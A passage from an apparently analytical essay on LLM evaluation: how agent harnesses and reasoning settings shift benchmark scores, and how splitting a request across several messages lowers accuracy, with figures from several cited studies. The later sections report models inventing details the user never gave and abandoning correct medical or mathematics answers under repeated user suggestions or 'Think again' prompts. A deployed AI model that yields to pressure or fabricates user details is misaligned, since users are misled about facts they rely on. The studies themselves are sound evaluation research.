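| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column, but they come from different reasoning settings, so comparing them is not a clean test. Within a row, the difference is always in the same direction and ranges from 36 to 81 points. This is far larger than the run-to-run noise seen on other benchmarks, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

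The adapted harness performed better and cost less at every setting, for example $17,332 instead of $26,098 at the maximum. On the games that the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted one.

The table also shows that the benefit of extra reasoning depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum reasoning adds 45 points in the standard harness but less than one point in the adapted one. A developer who tested only the standard harness would conclude that extra reasoning is very valuable for these games.

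GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores show that it can play these games as efficiently as people do when it keeps its earlier reasoning, and that the standard harness limits its performance. They don't show how much each of the two features contributed. Measuring that would take two more tests, one with only the preserved reasoning and one with only the summaries. They also don't show how often the model would repeat its success on the same game. ARC-AGI-3 grades agents on how many moves they need compared with people, so 70.3% doesn't mean that the model succeeds in 70% of runs.

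ARC Prize now reports both scores, and which one matters more depends on the question. It says the standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended this setup as the fair way to compare companies when OpenAI published its July results. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get. OpenAI has the better case for someone choosing a product, provided the product uses those settings. The standard harness is more useful for finding out how well a model performs without software built specifically for it.

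### Harness swaps compared with plain reruns

Most harness comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han repeated runs of the same combinations, testing seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model a single command-line tool. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, long instructions and automatic summaries.

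On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks (about six) in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same harness. A developer who switched harnesses might therefore attribute these changes to the new harness even when they are run-to-run variation. The tasks that only one particular harness solved were also different in the next run.

A much smaller test shows that a single run can easily mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tested three models in four harnesses on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, running each combination once. Changing only the harness lowered GPT-4o's score from 66.7% to 40.0%, or by four tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, or by two tasks, when it was rerun with nothing changed. If two harnesses are equally good and four tasks come out differently, all four will favour the same harness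 one time in eight, so even the largest difference is weak evidence. The evidence is somewhat stronger because the same harness, which makes the model alternate between written reasoning and actions, came last for all three models.

Some harness effects are much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Wang and colleagues ran five openly available models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. One group of tasks requires finding a fact in a patient history too long for the model to read at once. Gemma 4, a small model from Google, scored 49% on these tasks in the harness ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex, with standard deviations of three and five points between runs. Codex had no advantage on clinical calculations, where Gemma scored 9% with it and 13% with the harness Hermes.

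Wang and colleagues found that harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced any answer than in how well they did on the questions they all answered. Liu and Han traced one of the largest differences they found to a similar cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points, and the deficit coincided with responses that hit the output length limit. OpenCode doesn't continue such responses. This is another reason to count missing answers separately from wrong ones, since missing answers often result from a setting that is quick to change.

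These cases suggest that a harness matters most when it takes away something the task requires, such as memory of earlier steps or room to finish an answer. The ordinary coding harnesses all provide what most software tasks require, and the differences between them on those tasks are small. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it across benchmarks.

Stronger models may also depend less on their harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects SWE-bench scores that range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different harnesses, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the score of one of the strongest models available differed by 30 points between harnesses. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven harnesses, models with higher average scores varied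 less between harnesses on one of its success rates (a correlation of −0.73), but not on the other (+0.16).

### Crossing several models with several designs

A fixed-model comparison describes one model. Before applying the result to others, an evaluator can run several models under every design, which is called a crossed design. Liu and Han's results on their larger set of tasks show why this is worthwhile. The figures are differences in accuracy, in percentage points, over about 445 tasks (about 400 for Claude Opus 5.5):

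| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

How well OpenCode compares with the alternatives depends on the model. Tests with Qwen3.8-27B alone would suggest avoiding it, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it does slightly better than either alternative. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, solving 27 tasks in each of its two runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This gap was among the largest of 21 comparisons, so part of it may be luck, but its appearance in both runs makes it less likely to be luck alone.

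When the effect of a design depends on the model, statisticians call it an interaction. For two models and two designs, the interaction is the gain from the new design on one model minus the gain on the other. Replacing mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode lowers the score of Qwen3.8-27B by 9.2 points and raises that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 1.8, an interaction of 11 points. Averaging the two effects would give a loss of 3.7 points, which describes neither model. Liu and Han averaged over models only when comparing Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent, where the effect did not clearly differ between models. The average difference was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

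Crossing models with harnesses also helps detect models that developers have trained for a particular harness. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation, so a harness that discards it runs them under conditions that differ from their training. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while versions without that training varied far less. If this kind of training explains a result, a company's model should gain more from that company's harness than other models do.

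Claude Opus 5.5 shows little sign of such an advantage in Claude Code. It scored 2.0 points higher there than in mini-SWE-agent, but DeepSeek's model gained almost as much, at 1.6 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

The ARC-AGI-3 results don't allow the same test, because each company's models run in an adapter for that company's own features. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% with a provider adapter, according to Faisal, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones to benefit. If Google's model gains 48 points and OpenAI's gains 30, the difference could come from the models or the adapters. Ideally every model would run in every adapter, but that isn't possible when a feature such as stored private reasoning exists only in one company's service.

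Changing the harness can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% in the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. On ARC Prize's results page, which appears to list each model's best score, GPT-6.2 leads with 100% to Claude's 97.7%.

A fully crossed experiment also lets researchers divide the variation in scores by source. Wang and colleagues split it into parts due to the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and repeated runs. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter. This share depends on which models and harnesses are tested. The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-3 gives about 92%, because scores differ much more between the two setups than between the two models. Adding a model that scores near zero in both setups would sharply lower the share.

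The estimate for a single model-harness pair can shift for the same reason. *Harness-Bench* measures how much better each model does in each harness than their separate averages would predict. For the model GLM-5.3-Flash in the harness Goose, this difference was 4.6 points, but it fell to 1.9 when the researchers left one other model out of the calculation. Subtracting one gain from another, as with the 11-point figure above, avoids this problem.

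Testing every model with every design takes many runs. Three models, three designs, 100 tasks and five runs per task make 4,500 runs, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) needed 35,472 for three models and four harnesses across its benchmarks. A company that has settled on one model can skip most of these runs and compare designs on that model alone, but it should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model.

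### Extra attempts and the meaning of capability

Running more models doesn't solve the problem of unequal budgets. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test them and plan with them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the standard harness. But when a game scored below 80, Schema's developers reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. For the 99% score, they reran such games with a different model.

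Keeping the better of two attempts raises a score by itself, as restarting failed runs does. The gain from 13% to 95% is probably too large to be explained by this alone, but we can't tell from the score how much the harness contributed. A fair comparison would use one model throughout and either allow the standard harness the same second attempts or report only Schema's first attempts.

Spending more doesn't always raise scores, though. Liu and Han describe a comparison on a public benchmark of command-line tasks in which the same model scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens. In their own tests, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another.

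The design affects a system's capability as well as its reliability. At low reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in the other, with the same weights. If only the standard harness were available, small changes to the prompt would never reveal what the model could do, however many were compared. A low pass@k therefore shows that a model fails under the designs tested, but it may still succeed under a different one. A high pass@k is firmer evidence about capability, if lucky guesses are unlikely.

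Testing many designs and reporting the best one gives a better estimate of what a model can do, but it also favours designs that happened to have good runs. To address this, *Harness-Bench* selects each model's harness using one set of tasks and measures its score on a separate set.

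## The same request made in one message or several

People often tell a chatbot what they want bit by bit. Someone asks for a program, looks at the first draft, then mentions the input format and an exception. When the user gives each piece of information is part of the interaction design, so researchers can measure its effect by giving the same model the same request in one message and in several.

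Laban and Hayashi ran the best-known comparison of this kind in May 2025. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations, giving 15 models the same tasks in one message and spread over several. The work won an award at the machine-learning conference ICLR. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) praised its design and acknowledged concerns that its models were dated, but judged that its conclusions still applied to the best current models.

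### A snowball problem in five pieces

The researchers took instructions from existing benchmarks and split them into pieces. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. Eight melt each hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours. The split version gives the model these facts separately:

1. Someone wants to know how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight.
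2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that responds after the fourth piece will probably answer "three hours", which is correct for the facts it has. When the user mentions the melting, the model has to discard that answer and start again.

A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation and rewording it slightly. For example, if the model being tested asked how many snowballs Jay needed, the simulated user could reply with the fourth piece. Software checked each of the tested model's replies for an answer and graded any it found. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The model was not told that information would arrive in stages.

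The experiment had five conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full instruction | The original text in one message |
| Bullet list | All the pieces in one message |
| Piece by piece | At most one new piece in each message |
| Final recap | Piece by piece, then a last message repeating everything |
| Running recap | A new piece in each message, with all the earlier ones repeated |

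The bullet list is the most important control. Splitting an instruction across several messages changes its wording as well as its timing, and might lose a detail. If a model does well with the full instruction and with the list, but badly when it gets the pieces one at a time, the new wording can't be the main cause.

The tasks covered Python programming, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries, with about 100 instructions of each kind. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each of the first three conditions, except that two of the smaller models, Phi-4 and OLMo 2, skipped the summaries because the documents were too long for them. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini attempted the two recap conditions.

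### How far scores fell

These are the scores out of 100, averaged over the models:

| Task | Full instruction | Bullet list | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School mathematics | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The tasks in the first four rows are pass/fail, so their scores are accuracies. Captions and summaries allow partial credit. Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command A, whose caption score rose by 0.2 points. Scores for two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as those for the other models.

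The paper describes the average drop in three different ways:

- **39%** is the average relative loss. For each model, the researchers divided its piece-by-piece score by its full-instruction score on each task, then averaged the results over tasks and models. This gives a low-scoring task as much weight as a high-scoring one, so Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 11.6 to 1.6 on summaries counts as a loss of 86%.
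- **35%** appeared in the opening figure of the 2025 preprint, and Laban and Hayashi changed it to 39% in the conference version. Accuracy on the four pass/fail tasks fell by 35 percentage points, from 84% to 49%, which may be where the number came from.
- **25 points** refers to a fall from 90% to 65%, but the published scores don't produce those averages. Across all six tasks, the average fell by about 26 points, from 65.7 to 39.3.

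With the bullet list, models kept 95% of their full-instruction performance. This is partly due to selection, because the researchers had discarded instructions on which models scored less than 80% as well with the list as with the original in a preliminary test. But the selection also makes the list a more useful control, because it confirms that the remaining pieces contain the necessary information. Lost details therefore can't explain the much larger drop when models received the pieces one at a time.

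The grading can't explain the drop either, because it favoured the piece-by-piece condition. A model could answer after every message and only its best answer counted, whereas it had one attempt when the request came in a single message.

Two smaller experiments tested how much the number of messages matters. In the first, the researchers split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell from 81 to 38 when the instructions were split across just two messages. These instructions were more complex than most in the main experiment, so a message containing half of one could leave out a lot.

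In the other experiment, the simulated user asked the model to translate a ten-sentence German document. GPT-4o scored 40.9 on a standard measure of translation quality when it received two sentences at a time, and 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. Sending several messages therefore does not by itself make the model's answers worse. The model can translate new sentences without redoing the earlier ones, whereas in the snowball problem, learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

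### Early answers, recaps and hints

Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the drop to models answering too soon and then building on their own guesses. In one conversation about the calories in some pastries, Llama 3.1 8B invented four pastries that the user hadn't mentioned. It kept updating them as the user gave real details, and its final answer gave the calories for only one of the two kinds the user had asked about.

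In programming and mathematics, models averaged 31 points when they first answered in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they first answered in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since models may answer later on some kinds of task than on others.

The recaps provide stronger evidence. These are accuracies on the four pass/fail tasks:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
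| Full instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| Bullet list | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Piece by piece | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Running recap | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Final recap | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The running recap recovered 31% of the lost accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, while the final recap recovered about half for both. But the final recap had an advantage, because the model got another attempt and was told that its earlier answers were wrong. A real product also couldn't identify the last message in advance.

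Even with those advantages, the final recap did much worse than the bullet list, although both put all the information in one message. GPT-4o failed 40.9% of its piece-by-piece conversations, and it succeeded in 43% of those once the recap was added. The failed conversations probably involved harder tasks, but GPT-4o failed only 9.1% of its runs with the bullet list. Even if all the bullet-list failures were on tasks it had also failed piece by piece, it would have succeeded with the list in 78% of those cases. Something in the earlier conversation apparently made the model worse at tasks it could otherwise do.

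This supports the researchers' advice that users whose conversation has gone wrong should ask the model for one list of all the requirements and paste it into a new conversation. Warning the model in advance that information would come in stages improved scores by only about 1%.

### Temperature and the simulated user

Laban and Hayashi also tested whether a lower temperature would make conversations more reliable. They ran 40 pass/fail tasks 20 times each and measured the percentile gap.

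| Percentile gap, in points | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full instruction | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, piece by piece | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full instruction | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, piece by piece | 49.8 | 51.0 |

Lowering the temperature almost removed the variation when GPT-4o had the full instruction, but helped much less when the information came in pieces. Rounding differences on the server can still change a word in an early reply, and the rest of the conversation may then develop differently.

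The simulated user's messages also varied, because its temperature stayed at 1 in these tests. When the researchers set the user's temperature to 0 and left the model's at 1, the gap fell from 49.8 to 38.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.0 to 35.8 for GPT-4o. Part of the variation in the piece-by-piece condition therefore comes from the user rather than the model. A single fixed message doesn't add this variation, so comparing the gaps in the two conditions overstates how much more erratic the model itself becomes.

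### Did the models lose capability or reliability?

Laban and Hayashi treat the 90th percentile as a model's best-case performance and the 10th as its worst case. Averaged over the 15 models in the main experiment, the scores were:

| | Best case | Worst case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 76 | 53 | 24 |
| Bullet list | 75 | 49 | 26 |
| Piece by piece | 65 | 15 | 50 |

The researchers report that best-case performance fell by 16% and the gap grew by 112%. They conclude that models lost a little capability and a great deal of reliability. Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) repeat this interpretation in *SeDT*, calling the drop almost entirely a reliability failure.

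On pass/fail tasks, however, a fall in the average can produce the same pattern by itself. With ten runs, a task's percentile gap is 100 points whenever the model succeeds between two and eight times. Its best-case score reaches 100 as soon as two runs succeed. If a model had the same success rate on every task, the expected results would be:

| Success rate on every task | Best case | Worst case | Gap |
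|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| 80% | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| 50% | 99 | 1 | 98 |
| 20% | 65 | 0 | 65 |

A fall from 95% to 50% lowers the best case by one point and makes the gap eight times as large. A faulty tool or a badly written manual could have the same effect. Below 50%, the gap shrinks again even as the model gets worse.

Results for individual models fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 scored highly with full instructions, and its gap grew from 14 to 47 points when the information came in pieces. OLMo 2, a much weaker model, already had a gap of 47 points with full instructions. Its average performance halved when the information came in pieces, but its gap grew by only one point.

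A fairer test compares models with similar average scores under different conditions:

| Model and condition | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full instruction | 43 | 49 |
| OLMo 2, full instruction | 45 | 47 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, full instruction | 55 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, piece by piece | 44 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, piece by piece | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1, piece by piece | 49 | 47 |

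The strong models were about as erratic when given information piece by piece as Llama and OLMo were with full instructions. Claude 3 Haiku is a partial exception, because its gap was much smaller than GPT-4.1's in the piece-by-piece condition, although its average was only six points higher. The lower average probably explains much of the wider gap, but perhaps not all of it.

The finding is still useful in practice because it shows that many tasks became unpredictable, so starting again in a new conversation can help. If models had completely lost the ability to do some tasks and remained dependable on the rest, the average could have fallen without any increase in the gap. Reliability did fall by the definitions used here, but the split into capability and reliability doesn't show that piecemeal information damages reliability through a separate mechanism from the one that lowers the average.

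Setti and colleagues' proposed method shows the same link in the other direction. It labels earlier messages by their estimated relevance before the model gives its final answer. Average scores rose in all nine combinations of model and task, and the gap shrank in seven.

### Unclear intent and a rewriting step

Liu, Zhu and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026). They argue that users express themselves in fragments, and that a model fills the gaps with what an average user would probably want. The model may also mistake a user's correction for approval of its last answer. In their view, larger models won't solve this, because they only get better at guessing what the average user means.

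Their remedy is to have another language model read the conversation and rewrite it as one complete request, which the model doing the task then answers. The rewriter follows guidelines drawn from examples that pair a failed conversation with a successful single-message version of the same task. One guideline is to ignore the assistant's replies when collecting facts and figures. The researchers used five tasks of each kind to produce the guidelines and left those tasks out of the test.

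They tested three models on the four pass/fail tasks, with five runs per task. GPT-5.2 was the newest:

| Task | Full instruction | Piece by piece | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 83.2% | 39.4% | 69.1% |
| Database queries | 96.3% | 49.4% | 64.5% |
| Calls to software tools | 90.2% | 35.6% | 76.2% |
| School mathematics | 94.5% | 69.6% | 80.6% |

GPT-5.2's average fell to 48.5% and rose to 72.6% with rewriting. The paper gives the model's full-instruction average as 92.7%, but the mean of the four scores above is about 91%. Rewriting recovered a little over half of the loss by either figure.

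The researchers also put the pieces in a logical order to test whether the original order had confused the models. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy still fell from 86.9% to 53.6%, close to the original result, so a confusing order is not the main cause. With that model, a summary of the conversation raised accuracy only to 54.7% and a tool for storing facts about the user raised it to 56.5%, compared with 73.9% for rewriting. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models failed to work out how the user wanted to apply the facts, rather than forgetting them.

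Rewriting makes the request clearer, but it also hides the model's earlier replies from the model doing the task, so these results don't show that unclear intent is the cause. The results tables have no bullet-list condition to separate the two effects. In the original experiment, GPT-4o-mini reached 84.4% with a bullet list, about ten points more than with rewriting. The list had an advantage, since it used the prepared pieces while the rewriter had to extract them from a conversation. Even so, most of the benefit may come from putting the requirements in one fresh message.

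The theory also does a poor job of explaining wrong answers to the final message. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't recover details the user has left out, but by the end of these conversations, the simulated user has normally supplied everything. Missing details can explain a wrong early answer, but for the final answer to be wrong too, the model must also fail to correct the mistake once it has those details.

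GPT-5.2's results are another test of the split between capability and reliability. When it received the instructions piece by piece, all five runs had the same outcome on about 47% of tasks. If the model succeeded on half the runs of the other tasks, it must have failed every run on about 25% of all tasks. With full instructions, that share could have been at most 9%, because accuracy was 91%. By this estimate, the share of tasks it solved at least once in five runs fell by at least about 16 points, which is more than a minor loss of capability.

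### The model's own earlier replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They used all six kinds of task, set the temperature to zero and graded only the final answer.

| Model | Points lost when information came in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
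| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

All five models had substantial losses, and only GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 lost less than GPT-4o. Much of the apparent progress from the 26-point average loss in 2025 to Luna's 13.7 points is due to differences in the set-up, since GPT-4o lost 28 points in the original experiment and only 19 here. Within the new study, Luna's advantage over GPT-4o was less than six points. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were not tested.

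Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own replies caused the problem. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 4.1, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points on calls to software tools and fell by 13 on programming, perhaps because the models could no longer see their useful earlier drafts.

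On the pass/fail tasks, replacing the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into passes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these outcomes would have changed in any rerun, so the researchers also regenerated the final answer in 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations with the history unchanged. Replacing the replies gave scores 36 points higher than this plain rerun. Those 40 conversations were a selected set, so the 36-point difference isn't an estimate of the usual benefit.

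Another control tested whether the shorter history caused the gain. On 264 conversations, the researchers repeated the neutral text until it was as long as the original replies. The gain was 6.8 points, almost identical to the 6.9 points with short replacements. The content of the replies therefore mattered more than their length.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports a similar result in real conversations. Models often answered about as well without their earlier replies, and removing those replies partly restored performance in mathematics. Deleting all the earlier replies is a crude remedy, however, since Li and colleagues found that some of them help.

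Training can also reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait or ask for details while information was missing. They then trained each model to give the same final answer when the request came piece by piece as it gave to the bullet list. This recovered 75% to 100% of the lost accuracy in mathematics. Because the correct answers came from the models themselves, Chen and colleagues argue that the models already had the ability and that their behaviour in conversation kept them from using it. This fits the recap results, but training changes the model, so this isn't a fixed-model comparison.

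The size of the loss varies by system. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that search documents before answering. Some did worse as soon as the researchers reworded the question as conversational clues. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several messages, and at least one model kept nearly all its single-message performance. Without a bullet-list control, the test could not have separated the effect of rewording the question from the effect of spreading it over several messages.

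### Clinical questions and repeated challenges

A conversation can also go wrong because the user suggests something false. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions. They began with the correct answer and one wrong one, then suggested the other wrong answers one at a time instead of showing all the options at once. A model passed only if it chose correctly at the start and never switched.

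On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, average accuracy fell by 16.4 percentage points. The researchers also removed the correct answer and measured how often models kept choosing "none of the above", which fell by 32.4 points. On a set of real clinical cases, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, but its rate of correctly rejecting every option fell by 29.5.

These drops occur partly because the model makes several decisions, and the small chances of error add up. When all the options are in one message, it chooses only once. A model with perfectly stable preferences wouldn't have this problem, because if it preferred an answer to each alternative separately, it would also choose that answer when they appeared together.

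In a further test, models first rejected a wrong answer and then received either the correct answer or another wrong one. Their switching rates were often nearly the same in both cases, so willingness to switch didn't mean they could recognise a better answer. This experiment can't isolate the effect of splitting a request across messages, though, because a user who keeps proposing wrong diagnoses also pressures the model to agree.

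Pressure can lower accuracy even when a message adds no information. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Flash to "Think again" nine times after it answered mathematics questions. Accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. When the researchers repeated the question instead, accuracy changed by no more than 2.8 points. Like the translation test, this control suggests that the content of the messages matters more than their number.

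### What the simulated user leaves out

The user in the original experiment knows exactly what the task requires from the start. Real users may misunderstand a question, give up, or discover what they want only after seeing a draft. Laban and Hayashi argue that their experiment probably underestimates the problem, because every conversation can end with enough information to solve the task.

The error could also go the other way. Liu and colleagues point out that the simulated user doesn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. If the model said three hours, a person might reply, "No, you forgot that they melt," whereas the simulated user only supplies the next piece. A person might also give most of the details at once. Laban and Hayashi cite an experiment in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat included every detail 34% of the time. People often leave something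 out, then, but they don't necessarily reveal one fact per message. The conference version describes the simulated-user experiment as a stress test that doesn't directly measure natural conversations.

A company could use its own chat logs to estimate the effect of splitting a request across several messages for its customers. It could take conversations in which the customer eventually supplied all the necessary details, gather the customer's messages into one list, and give the list to the same model in a new conversation. It could then compare the results with those from rerunning the final message with the original history. Both versions need several runs and the same grader. The logs would show how real customers pace their requests, but the test would not capture how customers might have changed their messages if the earlier replies had been better.
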